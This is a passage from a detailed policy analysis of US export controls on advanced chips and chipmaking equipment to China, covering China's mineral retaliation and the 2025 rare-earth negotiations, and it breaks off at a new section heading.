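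It is much less clear that the allies' delay made the chip possible. By July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier, SMIC was already selling simpler 7-nanometre chips for mining cryptocurrency. Since at least early 2020, it had been working on the improved process used for Huawei. It also owned most of the machines it needed, since a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its 14-nanometre equipment for smaller chips. The Dutch government had blocked sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind, so SMIC used the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) kind and printed each fine pattern in several passes. Hogan (2023), in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China’s Chip Progress*, notes that SMIC could have legally bought the DUV machines either before October 2022 or afterwards, until the allied rules took effect.

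The delay probably had more effect on how many such chips SMIC could eventually make. An independent analyst cited by CSIS estimated that by the end of 2023 SMIC would have legally acquired enough advanced DUV machines to process more than 50,000 wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) a month, split between 14- and 7-nanometre chips.

One phone is weak evidence of China's chip output in 2023. It sold out almost immediately, which Hogan took as a sign of limited supply, and Raimondo said there was "no evidence" that China could make the chips at scale (CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*). Estimates of SMIC's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, were around 50 percent. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reached 76 percent in its early 7-nanometre production in 2017.

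Phone chips are also a poor guide to AI chips, which are much larger. Rhodium Group's *All In* gives an example in which a wafer has 20 random defects and each ruins one chip. If the wafer holds 600 phone processors, 580 work, a yield of 97 percent. If it holds 66 chips the size of an A100, only 46 work, a yield of 70 percent. A factory that can make phone chips at a tolerable cost may therefore struggle to make AI chips.

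The phone also does not show whether SMIC obtained its equipment illegally. Some people in the industry told CSIS that SMIC was lying to suppliers about what it would do with their machines, while others denied that anyone was diverting whole machines. But CSIS thinks SMIC broke the 2020 rule simply by using American equipment to make chips for Huawei. If so, part of the problem was enforcement, which earlier allied controls would not have solved.

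Observers drew opposite lessons from Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. The Hudson Institute published *Mate 60 Pro Proves American Export Bans Are Working*, while The Strategist's *Huawei’s new Mate 60 phones are a lesson in unintended consequences* called the 14-nanometre restriction "one of the more overt failures". Both can be right, because the controls did not stop SMIC at 14 nanometres, but nothing in the phone suggested that China could make chips beyond 7 nanometres at a competitive cost.

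### The repairs of October 2023

The chip controls also had a loophole that no ally was responsible for. The 2022 rule restricted a GPU only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. By early November 2022 Nvidia had announced the A800, which kept the A100's processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. One researcher put the loss of overall performance at less than 10 percent, while other reports put it at 10 to 30 percent. BIS concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*.

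This weakens the first step in Rasser and Wolf's argument. Washington had hurried to keep the H100 out of China, but Chinese companies could then legally buy a chip close to it. Rasser and Wolf had noticed the A800 and said its performance would need watching.

BIS closed the gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the limit on data exchange and used two other measures:

- **Total processing performance** is, roughly, the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
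- **Performance density** is that total divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

A data-centre chip now needed a licence, with a presumption of denial, if its total processing performance reached 4,800, or if that figure reached 1,600 and its performance density reached 5.92. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one large one. BIS set the threshold just below the A100's density of 6.04. The new rules covered the A800 and H800. They also applied to sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad and to dozens more countries from which chips might reach China.

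Raimondo later warned chip designers that if they worked around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*). Controlling the A800 had taken more than 11 months, part of which was spent on arguments inside the government. According to The Wire China, Raimondo's department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the other agencies and the White House refused.

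The update also extended American controls to another Dutch machine. The Dutch rules covered DUV machines that could align successive patterns to within 1.5 nanometres. The United States raised the limit to 2.4, which took in an older ASML model, and claimed authority over such machines even if they contained no American parts. Countries with equivalent controls were exempt, but under the new limit the Dutch controls were no longer equivalent. Less than seven weeks after the Dutch rules took effect, the United States had again acted first and needed to negotiate afterwards.

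### China's slow answer

For months, China's response had little effect on Americans. It complained in diplomatic meetings, filed a case at the World Trade Organization and considered a subsidy plan worth more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion), which it then reportedly put on hold. Its officials also tried to keep the allies from joining the controls. In March 2023, its ambassador to the Netherlands told a Dutch newspaper that "China won't just swallow this".

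China took stronger measures in the spring. Its regulators were slowing or blocking almost all mergers that involved American chip companies, and they opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. In May they barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. CSIS had estimated that losing the whole Chinese market would cost Micron $3.3 billion in annual sales, but the ban was only partial. On 3 July, almost nine months after the American rule, MOFCOM announced that exporters would need licences for two chip materials, gallium and germanium. Gallium is used in high-performance chips, including some in advanced American weapons. China had a near-monopoly on it, according to Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs (2023).

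That spring, CSIS gave several reasons why China's first response had looked so weak. Policy takes time to prepare, and the timing and breadth of the October rule had surprised Beijing. China's main response, replacing foreign technology, was already well under way, so it had little new to announce. An American official thought China's chip industry was already receiving more subsidy than it could usefully absorb.

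Cutting off rare earths was China's strongest possible response, but it was risky. China's 2010 curbs on Japan had prompted a rush to develop other sources, and CSIS thought another cutoff would do the same. A severe response might also have driven undecided countries such as South Korea and Germany towards Washington. CSIS inferred that Beijing had decided a cutoff would do more harm than good, and concluded that China "had few good options to respond".

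That conclusion was premature. Rasser and Wolf had likewise called curbs on rare earths "unlikely because it would be highly escalatory". Gallium and germanium are not rare earths, so their prediction technically held in 2023, but MOFCOM was now using China's hold on critical minerals in much the way they had doubted it would.

Rhodium Group observed in October 2023 that the retaliation "did little to temper" American controls, and BIS tightened the chip rules that same month. It is also unclear which measure Beijing meant the mineral licensing to answer, because the Dutch had announced their rules only days or weeks earlier and the Japanese rules were about to take effect. If Beijing was responding to the allies' decisions as much as to the October 2022 rule, then agreement among allies provoked retaliation too.

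## December 2024: a delayed update, stockpiling and a next-day mineral ban

On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued its next large set of chip controls. More than 13 months had passed since it fixed problems with its earlier controls in October 2023. Chinese companies had known roughly what was coming since at least the summer and had used the time to stockpile. The day after the rules came out, China banned exports of several minerals to the United States.

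### Memory, machines and 140 companies

The main new target was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. With slower memory, the processor sits idle much of the time. Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Gregory Allen explains in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* that earlier rules mostly did not restrict HBM, so Huawei could buy it for its own AI chips, chiefly from Samsung.

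BIS set the limit for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at a bandwidth of 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory package. That bans everything newer than HBM2, a generation from 2016. Sellers may still ship HBM2, but only directly to the final user, who must not use it for AI. According to CSIS, two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, held 91 percent of the HBM market in 2023. Both make their memory with American equipment, so BIS could apply the control to them through the foreign direct product rule without waiting for South Korea to adopt its own.

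The package also restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). To enforce these controls abroad, BIS wrote two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. Both cover a foreign-made machine if it contains a single chip made with American tools, and BIS presumes that every chip is. Allen notes that this could conceivably cover every chipmaking machine on earth, including Chinese ones. One version applies to advanced machines going anywhere in China, and the other to a much longer list of machines, but only if one of 16 organisations on the Entity List is involved. Nine of the 16 were new to the list, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced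 Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

BIS largely exempted shipments from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption depended on where a machine shipped from. Tokyo Electron could send one to China from Japan under Japanese law, but the same machine sent from Malaysia came under American law. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not among the 33. Countries outside the group could escape the rule on advanced machines by adopting equivalent controls, so the rule rewarded allies that had already done so.

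Finally, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese equipment makers and their subsidiaries. This was partly meant to help allies. Dutch and Japanese licensing offices have fewer staff than BIS, and a list of names is easier to apply than a rule about what a factory might be making.

The rules took effect at once, but companies had until 31 December to comply with the memory controls and most of the equipment controls.

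### Why it took more than a year

Allen and Patel discussed the update on the day of its release with Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, in a conversation published as *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024). Allen blamed the delay on the number of parties BIS had to satisfy. The Commerce, State and Defense departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House all had a say, and American industry lobbied every one of them. Japan and the Netherlands had their own equipment controls to protect, and South Korea, Taiwan and several European governments also had companies at stake. The result was more than 200 pages that everyone could "agree" to.

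BIS gave a different reason for the length. It wanted to hurt China's production of advanced chips without disrupting ordinary trade, and it said that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls". It was also still working through public comments on the 2023 rules.

Some of the compromises were omissions, the largest of which was CXMT. The company is China's leading maker of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, and one of two Chinese firms with a credible route to making advanced HBM. It had expanded from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024 and was Applied Materials' biggest Chinese customer. Allen cites an unconfirmed DigiTimes Asia report that Japan had argued forcefully against listing CXMT. He thinks Tokyo may have warned that it would keep approving sales to the company whatever Washington did.

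Several of Huawei's chip factories were also missing. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that officials had argued intensely over how to treat them. One said that some were not yet operating, so nobody could be sure they would make advanced chips. Patel objects that a company buys the machines before it makes the chips. A government that waits until a factory makes advanced chips will list it after most of its equipment has arrived.

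### One update a year

Allen's central complaint was that the government "manages only one update per year" while Chinese buyers and their suppliers constantly look for legal loopholes. The 2022 rule, for example, restricted DRAM production at 18 nanometres and below, and according to Patel, CXMT simply relabelled its 17-nanometre process as 18.5. BIS responded in December 2024 with limits based on physical measurements of the memory cell.

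Buyers can also learn from a long public debate what to stock up on. CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for HBM in February 2024, shortly after American commentators had named HBM as a logical next target. Reuters reported in late July that Washington was likely to restrict HBM itself, and by early August Chinese companies were stockpiling it on a large scale. They then had almost five months until the compliance date. Schneider expected planes full of memory to fly to China over the holidays. Patel defended the final month of grace, arguing that manufacturers needed time to deal with their stock of older HBM that Nvidia no longer wanted.

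Allen concludes in the CSIS report that quick, simple and frequent rules would work better than an elaborate one that comes too late, and that delaying for more consultation "is, in and of itself, a policy decision".

BIS issued its big packages roughly once a year, but it also acted between them. It issued corrections in April 2024. In early November, after it emerged that TSMC had been making AI chips for Huawei, the American government ordered TSMC to stop shipping such chips to China rather than wait for the December package. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) was already amending the December rule by mid-January. The government can evidently move faster when it is dealing with one company or tidying up its own text. Changes took a year when they required agencies, companies and allies to agree on new limits.

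### What the equipment makers sold

Patel said the 2022 rule frightened the equipment industry until Chinese buyers saw how many loopholes it had and began a buying spree. China's share of the major equipment companies' sales rose from around 30 percent to the high forties, peaking at 49 percent at some of them.

The peak matches a single quarter, the first of 2024, when China bought a record 49 percent of ASML's lithography systems by value, or around €2 billion, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. That is a smaller share, a little under 40 percent, of the total sales of €5.3 billion reported by ASML (2024), which include servicing. ASML's system sales worldwide had also fallen by about 30 percent from the quarter before, so China's share may have risen partly because other customers were buying less.

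Other companies' figures are lower but still high. Lam Research made 39 percent of its revenue in China in the quarter to June 2024 and 37 percent in the following quarter. Tokyo Electron and Screen, another Japanese supplier, made about 45 percent of their equipment sales in China between April and September, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

Dollar totals are better evidence than shares. TrendForce (2025) reported a House committee's finding that Chinese firms bought $38 billion of tools from the five largest suppliers in 2024. Those purchases made up 39 percent of the suppliers' revenue and were 66 percent higher than in 2022, which implies about $23 billion that year. The buying spree did happen, on about the scale Patel described, though no whole-year share reaches 49 percent.

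Allen thought this was stockpiling. He said China had bought three to five years' worth of equipment, and ASML reported that its Chinese customers were struggling to install machines as fast as they bought them. Fortune's *Dutch semiconductor giant ASML blames transition year as high-end chip demand slumps* (2024) describes a rush in 2023 to get advanced machines before the Dutch limits came fully into force on 1 January 2024. ASML's record quarter began that day, so a last-minute rush for the newly restricted models cannot explain it. Allen believes buyers were by then preparing for limits that did not yet exist.

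He predicted that Chinese demand would drop within a year or two, and it did. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell by 8.4 percentage points to 34.3 percent in early 2025, partly because the company had moved some shipments forward to the previous quarter, according to Tokyo Electron's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. China's share of ASML's sales was down to 19 percent by the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce (2026) reported. Earlier stockpiling would produce such a drop, but so would foreign toolmakers losing business to Chinese ones, which TrendForce also reports.

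The December rule did little about machines already in China. If a supplier had delivered a tool to a warehouse, the buyer could later move it to the factory it was meant for without a new licence, because BIS did not count that as a transfer.

There is less evidence on memory. Patel estimated that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM sales, so the trade was large. Allen calls the stockpiling "massive" but gives no quantity, so it is hard to say how many months or years of Huawei's production the delay made possible.

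### Could Washington have gone faster?

Defenders of the delay usually argue that controls imposed without allies only shift sales to foreign suppliers. Raimondo said that week that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe. Later findings support her. According to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*, the House committee found that mismatched American, Japanese and Dutch rules had let foreign companies sell to some Chinese firms that American companies could not supply. American companies had also got around the rules by expanding production abroad, Lam in Malaysia and Applied Materials in Singapore.

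Schneider disagreed that this required anyone's consent. Almost every chipmaking machine depends on American technology, so Washington could have extended the foreign direct product rule to Japanese and Dutch companies and fined those that disobeyed. He thought the Biden administration knew it had this power but was unwilling to use it on friends. The objection to his plan is political, as France's defiance of Reagan in 1982 suggests. Still, the December rule did extend to South Korean toolmakers, and Allen suggests that Seoul might even prefer this, because a government whose companies obey an American rule has less to fear from Beijing than one that passes its own.

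The defence is much weaker for memory than for machines. SK Hynix and Samsung were the only important foreign suppliers of HBM. BIS controlled their exports under the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which it had created in October 2022, so it could have done this in October 2023, before the stockpiling began. The obstacle was the harm to Samsung, which was failing to sell its HBM to Nvidia and needed its Chinese customers. That may be a good reason to consult South Korea, but it is different from the risk of foreign suppliers filling a gap.

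Defenders also point out that much of the equipment was for older types of chips, which China may legally make. Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, attributed Lam's strong Chinese sales in mid-2024 to specialty and mature chips, and Allen agreed that China was buying more of this equipment because it could not get the best tools. But many of the same machines can make both older and advanced chips, and SemiAnalysis, in a passage Allen quotes, accuses SMIC of using its 28-nanometre tools to make 7-nanometre chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that ASML sold most of its immersion lithography systems, the kind SMIC used for its 7-nanometre chips, to China in 2024. So the $38 billion overstates what China spent on advanced production, but subtracting the "mature" purchases would not give a reliable figure.

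Allen claims that faster rules would have achieved more, not that the earlier controls had failed. SMIC had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month but was stuck in the low tens of thousands, Allen writes. The head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said that money was not its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### Announcement 46

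MOFCOM replied on 3 December with a notice of barely a page. As translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) has two clauses:

1. It prohibits exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes.
2. It bars, "in principle", exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and orders stricter checks on graphite.

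In a further sentence, MOFCOM threatens legal action against anyone, in any country, who passes such goods of Chinese origin to an American buyer. Chinese export rules had not previously contained such a broad ban on re-export, according to Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US*. The ban resembles the American practice of controlling goods after they leave the country. MOFCOM suspended the mineral clause in November 2025 but kept the military one, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms.

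The notice cites national security and non-proliferation and does not mention chips, but its timing, one day after the US update, leaves little doubt that it was retaliation. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* calls it the first Chinese mineral restriction aimed at the United States alone. About a week later, China opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia. Foreign officials told Allen's team that Chinese diplomats had privately admitted such cases were retaliation for export controls.

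China took almost nine months to restrict any minerals after the October 2022 rule, but this time most of the work was already done. MOFCOM had just merged its scattered controls into a single dual-use list. Gallium and germanium already needed licences, as antimony had since September 2024, so officials only had to start refusing them for exports to the United States. Beijing had probably also prepared the notice in advance. The October 2022 rule had been a surprise, but newspapers had been discussing the December package for months. If Beijing did prepare early, the delay that let Chinese companies stockpile also gave their government time to plan its retaliation.

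Washington negotiated the December package with other governments for longer than it had negotiated the October 2022 rule, but China still retaliated against the United States, and responded much faster than it had to the earlier rule. China left Japan and the Netherlands out of the mineral ban.

### Prices and supply after the ban

CSIS judged at the time that the ban was "largely symbolic". China had sent the United States no unprocessed gallium or germanium in the previous year, and its antimony shipments had already fallen 97 percent under the licensing rule. The price of antimony had nearly doubled before the ban, from $8.91 a pound in July to $17.50 in November, according to the US Geological Survey's *Antimony* (2025).

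The Survey's figures for the following year differ sharply between minerals (Klochko, 2026, *Antimony*; Schnebele, 2026, *Gallium*; Tolcin, 2026, *Germanium*). The 2025 figures are estimates.

| | US imports, 2024 | US imports, 2025 | Average price, 2024 | Average price, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimony (imports of oxide, price of metal) | 24,000 tonnes | 39,000 tonnes | $10.24 per pound | $25 per pound |
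| Gallium metal | 11,000 kg | 25,000 kg | $439 per kg | $580 per kg |
| Germanium metal | 21,000 kg | 7,000 kg | $1,991 per kg | $4,100 per kg |

American buyers paid more for all three minerals, but the import figures show scarcity only for germanium. Tolcin attributes the fall in germanium imports to the ban. China's total germanium exports also dropped by more than half, which left other countries with less to resell.

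Antimony and gallium still reached the United States through other countries. BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025), a Reuters investigation, found that 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides arrived from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, more than in almost the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony. The Thai subsidiary of a Chinese producer shipped about 27 times as much to the United States as a year earlier. One American dealer said he got about 200 kilograms of gallium a month from China, relabelled as iron, zinc or art supplies and sent through another Asian country. He wanted 500, but large shipments drew attention. American law does not forbid such purchases. China, facing the same problem that the United States has with smuggled Nvidia chips, began a campaign against the trade in May 2025.

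The ban also encouraged the United States to find new suppliers, much as American controls had encouraged China to do. In October 2025 a company with a conditional $80 million government award broke ground on an antimony mine in Idaho, and the next month another company began mining in Montana. The United States had not produced primary gallium since 1987, and the government also put $29.9 million into a plant in Louisiana to recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste.

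## Geneva and London, May–June 2025: controls imposed in order to be traded

In the earlier cases, American officials had a legal or security reason for a restriction before anyone proposed trading it away. In late May 2025 the Trump administration restricted several exports to China, including a gas used to make plastics, largely so that it could offer to lift the restrictions. It wanted China to speed up shipments of rare earths, which had slumped after China responded to new American tariffs by requiring licenses to export them. The two governments agreed on an exchange in London in June, and by early July the United States had lifted its main restrictions.

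### From tariffs to a truce

Trump announced the tariffs on 2 April 2025. Two days later China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025 of The Ministry of Commerce* (2025) also covers their alloys and oxides and some finished magnets. It took effect on the day of issue and applies to exports to every country.

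Trump raised the new tariff on Chinese goods to 84 percent on 8 April and 125 percent a day later, China Daily (2025) reported. Negotiators met in Geneva the following month and published a joint statement on 12 May. Each side cut its new tariffs to 10 percent for 90 days, while a separate 20 percent American tariff over the fentanyl trade stayed in place, according to the law firm Fredrikson (2025).

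China's one promise beyond tariffs in the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025) is to lift or pause any "non-tariff countermeasures" it had adopted against the United States from 2 April onwards.

American officials thought this covered rare earths. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, later complained, "We haven't seen the flow of some of those critical minerals" (quoted in Ford Authority, 2025). But the licensing rule applied to every country and cited national security and non-proliferation, so China could deny that it was a countermeasure against the United States. When a reporter asked MOFCOM on 29 May what it would take to lift the controls, its spokeswoman named no conditions and called such controls "an international common practice" (MOFCOM, 2025).

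### The guidance on Huawei's chips

On 13 May, the day after the joint statement, BIS warned companies about Huawei's Ascend AI chips. In the original version of its press release, it said that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls.

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) applies an existing rule to China's advanced chips. The rule forbids anyone to buy, use, store or transport an item while knowing that it is connected with a breach of American export law. BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably used American software to design the chips, or American technology to make them, and that somebody therefore probably needed an American licence. If nobody had one, making the chips was a violation, and anyone who then used them might be committing another. BIS applied this presumption to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D,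 and threatened fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. It exempted only people who obtained a chip to test what it could do.

On this reading, a Chinese company that ran a Chinese chip in China risked prosecution in the United States. MOFCOM said the guidance seriously violated the Geneva consensus. BIS then softened its release. The revised version, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), refers to the "risks of using" the chips. MOFCOM replied that the reworded guidance was as discriminatory as before (CGTN, 2025). On 21 May it threatened legal action against companies that complied, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance on Huawei* (2025).

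The text of the Geneva agreement gave little support to Beijing's complaint. It does not mention American export controls, and the guidance interpreted an old rule without adding a new one. The closest it comes to a relevant commitment is a line in the preamble about "mutual opening, continued communication, cooperation, and mutual respect". Beijing's complaint makes sense only if both sides had understood that they would stop adding pressure while they talked. On 2 June MOFCOM traced the consensus to both Geneva and a telephone call between the two presidents on 17 January (CGTN's *China says U.S. seriously undermines consensus reached during Geneva talks*, 2025). According to Just Security, too, China saw even a small change in export control policy as breaking the spirit of the deal. Washington's complaint about rare earths was weak for much the same reason, since the promise it relied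 on did not mention them.

It is unclear whether the American trade negotiators knew the release was coming. Its timing may be explained by the Commerce Department's own deadline. The release also announced the end of the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era limit on chip exports worldwide, which companies would otherwise have had to follow from 15 May. The department may simply have added its other chip announcements.

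### Letters to exporters

Within two weeks of Geneva, the United States began responding to the slow rare earth shipments. On 23 May BIS sent Enterprise Products, a Texas energy company, an is-informed letter requiring a licence to ship ethane or butane to China. By the end of the month, the three main suppliers of chip design software had letters too. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May (Synopsys, 2025). Cadence's letter required a licence for design software and technology whenever a party to the sale was in China, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). The software letters covered far more than the control Washington had imposed in 2022 on software for one advanced type of transistor.

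BIS also suspended licences it had already granted for machine tools and aviation equipment. John Larkin, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, writes in AmCham China's *Escalate or Stabilize?* that some of these supported China's own aircraft programmes. Reuters' *Enterprise Products says its China exports could fall due to license requirement* (2025) reports that "a broad swathe of companies" had been ordered to stop shipping without a licence.

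Letters suited this purpose because they are quick to send and easy to withdraw. BIS can cancel one letter with another, but taking a company off the Entity List is much harder.

### Why ethane gives the purpose away

BIS told Enterprise Products that ethane and butane posed an "unacceptable risk" of military use in China, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2025). The Export Control Reform Act ties controls to national security or foreign policy, so BIS needed such a reason. But ethane is mainly used to make ethylene, a basic petrochemical. Just Security notes that ethane has little connection with arms production and that China could buy it elsewhere.

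BIS dropped the butane requirement within about two weeks, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. A defender of the control could say that any industrial input helps the military of a country whose civilian and defence industries work closely together, but that would apply to butane as well.

BIS's next steps are even harder to explain as a precaution. On 3 June it told Enterprise that it intended to refuse permission for three cargoes of ethane, totalling 2.2 million barrels. On 25 June, after the London talks, it wrote again to say that Enterprise could now load its tankers, send them to foreign ports and anchor there, but could not unload in China without further permission. Enterprise attached the letter to a second *Form 8-K* (2025). The arrangement put the cargoes where Washington could release them as soon as China delivered its side of the bargain, but it did nothing to address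 a military use of the gas.

American officials openly linked the controls to Chinese rare earth exports. On 9 June the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington could lift its recent controls if China sped up deliveries of rare earths and magnets (Air Freight News, 2025). According to S&P Global, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said to expect the removal of measures the United States had "put on when those rare earths were not coming".

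The restriction was expensive for US ethane exporters. China had taken about 46 percent of US ethane exports in 2024, and shipments there stopped once BIS required licences, according to OPIS's *Enterprise Reveals Potential Easing of Curbs on Ethane Exports to China*. Fortune (2025) reported that exporters could not easily send the cargoes elsewhere and that Enterprise lost at least one customer.

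### The exchange in London

Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June but published no text. The next day Trump announced that China would supply magnets and any necessary rare earths "up front", and that the United States would provide "what was agreed to", including access to its universities for Chinese students (Trivium China, 2025). The terms remained uncertain until 26 June, according to CSIS's *London Calling*. On 27 June MOFCOM said it would approve export applications for eligible items and the United States would remove "a series of restrictive measures" (CGTN, 2025).

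China would give American carmakers and manufacturers rare-earth licences for only six months, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by investingLive. The newspaper's sources said the limit would preserve Beijing's leverage if the trade war flared up again (Quartz, *The U.S.-China deal on rare-earth mineral exports has a time limit*). China made no commitment on certain magnets for American fighter jets and missiles, and Washington kept its controls on advanced AI chips (Capital Brief, citing Reuters). CSIS believes the United States also promised, at least implicitly, not to issue new export controls. It also counts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip as part of the bargain, though Chinese officials denied asking for them.

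BIS withdrew the design-software restriction on 2 July (Synopsys, 2025), 34 days after imposing it. The ethane requirement, which had lasted 40 days, ended the same day (Bloomberg Government, *US Lifts Rules for Ethane Exports to China, Producers Say*, 2025). Companies also received notices allowing them to resume selling aircraft engines to China, according to a report republished by Fudan University.

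### How far rare earth exports fell

Customs data do not support CSIS's claim that China stopped rare earth exports "entirely" in mid-May, after the guidance on Huawei's chips. Exports of rare earths of all kinds rose 23 percent in May to 5,865 tonnes, the most in a year, according to The Standard's *China's rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs* (2025). But that total includes many products outside the licensing rule, so a better measure is magnet exports, which did collapse.

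| 2025 | China's magnet exports, all countries (tonnes) | To the United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| March | about 5,400 | about 620 (January–March average) |
| April | about 2,630 | 246 |
| May | 1,238 | 46 |
| June | 3,188 | 353 |
| July | 5,577 | 619 |

The April and May figures come from *Rare earth permanent magnets' exports in May 2025 hit a new historical* (2025) by SMM, a Chinese metals information service. The rounded ones are calculated from percentages and totals there and in Adamas Intelligence's *China-US deal*. The June figures are from Profit's *China's rare earth magnet exports to U.S. jump 660% in June* (2025). Kitco (2025) gives the July total, and Bloomberg Government's *China's Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025) gives the American share.

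At the lowest point, China's magnet exports were down 77 percent from March, and those to the United States were down more than 90 percent from their average early in the year. A complete halt in approvals for a week or two in late May might not show up in monthly totals, which also mix controlled magnets with uncontrolled ones. But SMM reports that buyers in Germany and Vietnam had obtained some licences.

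The data also cast doubt on the guidance as the cause. Magnet exports had halved in April, weeks before BIS issued it. They would probably have fallen further in May anyway, because the licensing rule covered all of May but not the first few days of April. Adamas Intelligence says a licence could take more than 45 business days, so even a company that applied at once might have waited until June. Customs officers also delayed magnets that needed no licence, because all rare earth magnets share one customs code. They held shipments until exporters proved that the magnets contained no controlled metals. On 15 May, AP News' *China blasts new US rule banning use of Huawei's Ascend advanced computer* (2025) reported that Beijing was protesting against the guidance but still going ahead with lifting its own countermeasures.

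CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* argues that China held back licences to bring the Americans back to negotiations. That remains plausible, but a deliberate slowdown is hard to distinguish from a new licensing system with thousands of applications waiting.

Carmakers felt the shortage first. Fortune (2025) reported that Ford idled its Explorer factory in Chicago for a week in May because it lacked rare earth materials, and that Ford's chief executive described supply in mid-June as "hand-to-mouth". Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant* adds that Ford had brought forward a week of planned downtime, so it may have lost less production than a week's stoppage suggests. On 7 May, before the Geneva talks, a congressman blamed the stoppage on a mineral shortage.

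European manufacturers suffered too. On 4 June CLEPA, the association of European car-parts makers, reported that several production lines and plants had shut down (*Urgent action needed as China's export restrictions on rare earths disrupt European*, 2025). Its members had filed several hundred licence applications since early April, and China had granted only a quarter of them, according to Bursa's *European auto parts factories closed*. BMW said the shortage affected part of its supplier network but none of its own plants, while Mercedes-Benz was not yet affected (The Financial Express).

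### What each side gained

By July, magnet shipments to the United States had returned to their level at the start of the year. If the letters helped, they worked quickly. Their contribution is hard to isolate, though, because China had promised before the London talks to let rare earths flow, and licences were bound to come through eventually. Trivium China's *US, China confirm their agreement on rare earth exports* (2025) points out that Beijing had already agreed to this several times and judges Beijing's position "fundamentally unchanged".

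At best, Washington recovered most of what it had before 4 April, on worse terms. US manufacturers depended on short-term licences, and some arms suppliers had no assurance of getting any. Other materials stayed scarce much longer. Chinese exports to the United States of yttrium oxide, which protects jet engines from heat, fell by about 75 percent in 2025 and began to recover only in March 2026, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy.

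China gave up less, keeping its licensing system and getting the United States to remove measures that were only weeks old. It also learned that a shortage of car parts could bring American officials to negotiate over export controls. But the shortage gave China's customers a reason to find other suppliers. The European Commission identified 13 new minerals projects outside the EU, and its industry commissioner, Stéphane Séjourné, said China's curbs "increase our will to diversify".

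The United States lost little security by trading away the ethane control, because the control had provided little. Bargaining with design software was more serious, because American companies dominate it and Chinese chip designers depend on it. The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025) also notes strong concern in both American parties about exporting chip technology to China. The restriction lasted 34 days, too short to set those designers back far, and some regained access even sooner, in early June. But it showed them that Washington could cut them off without notice.

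Beijing moved money to domestic developers of design software, but CSIS does not say how much. Some of it might have gone to them anyway, since The Strategist reports that China's latest national chip fund would concentrate on design and lithography, where the country lags most. Still, the effort stayed urgent after the restriction ended. The United States gained about five weeks of pressure but gave its customers a lasting reason to replace its software.

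## The Affiliates Rule and the Busan truce, September 2025 to January 2027

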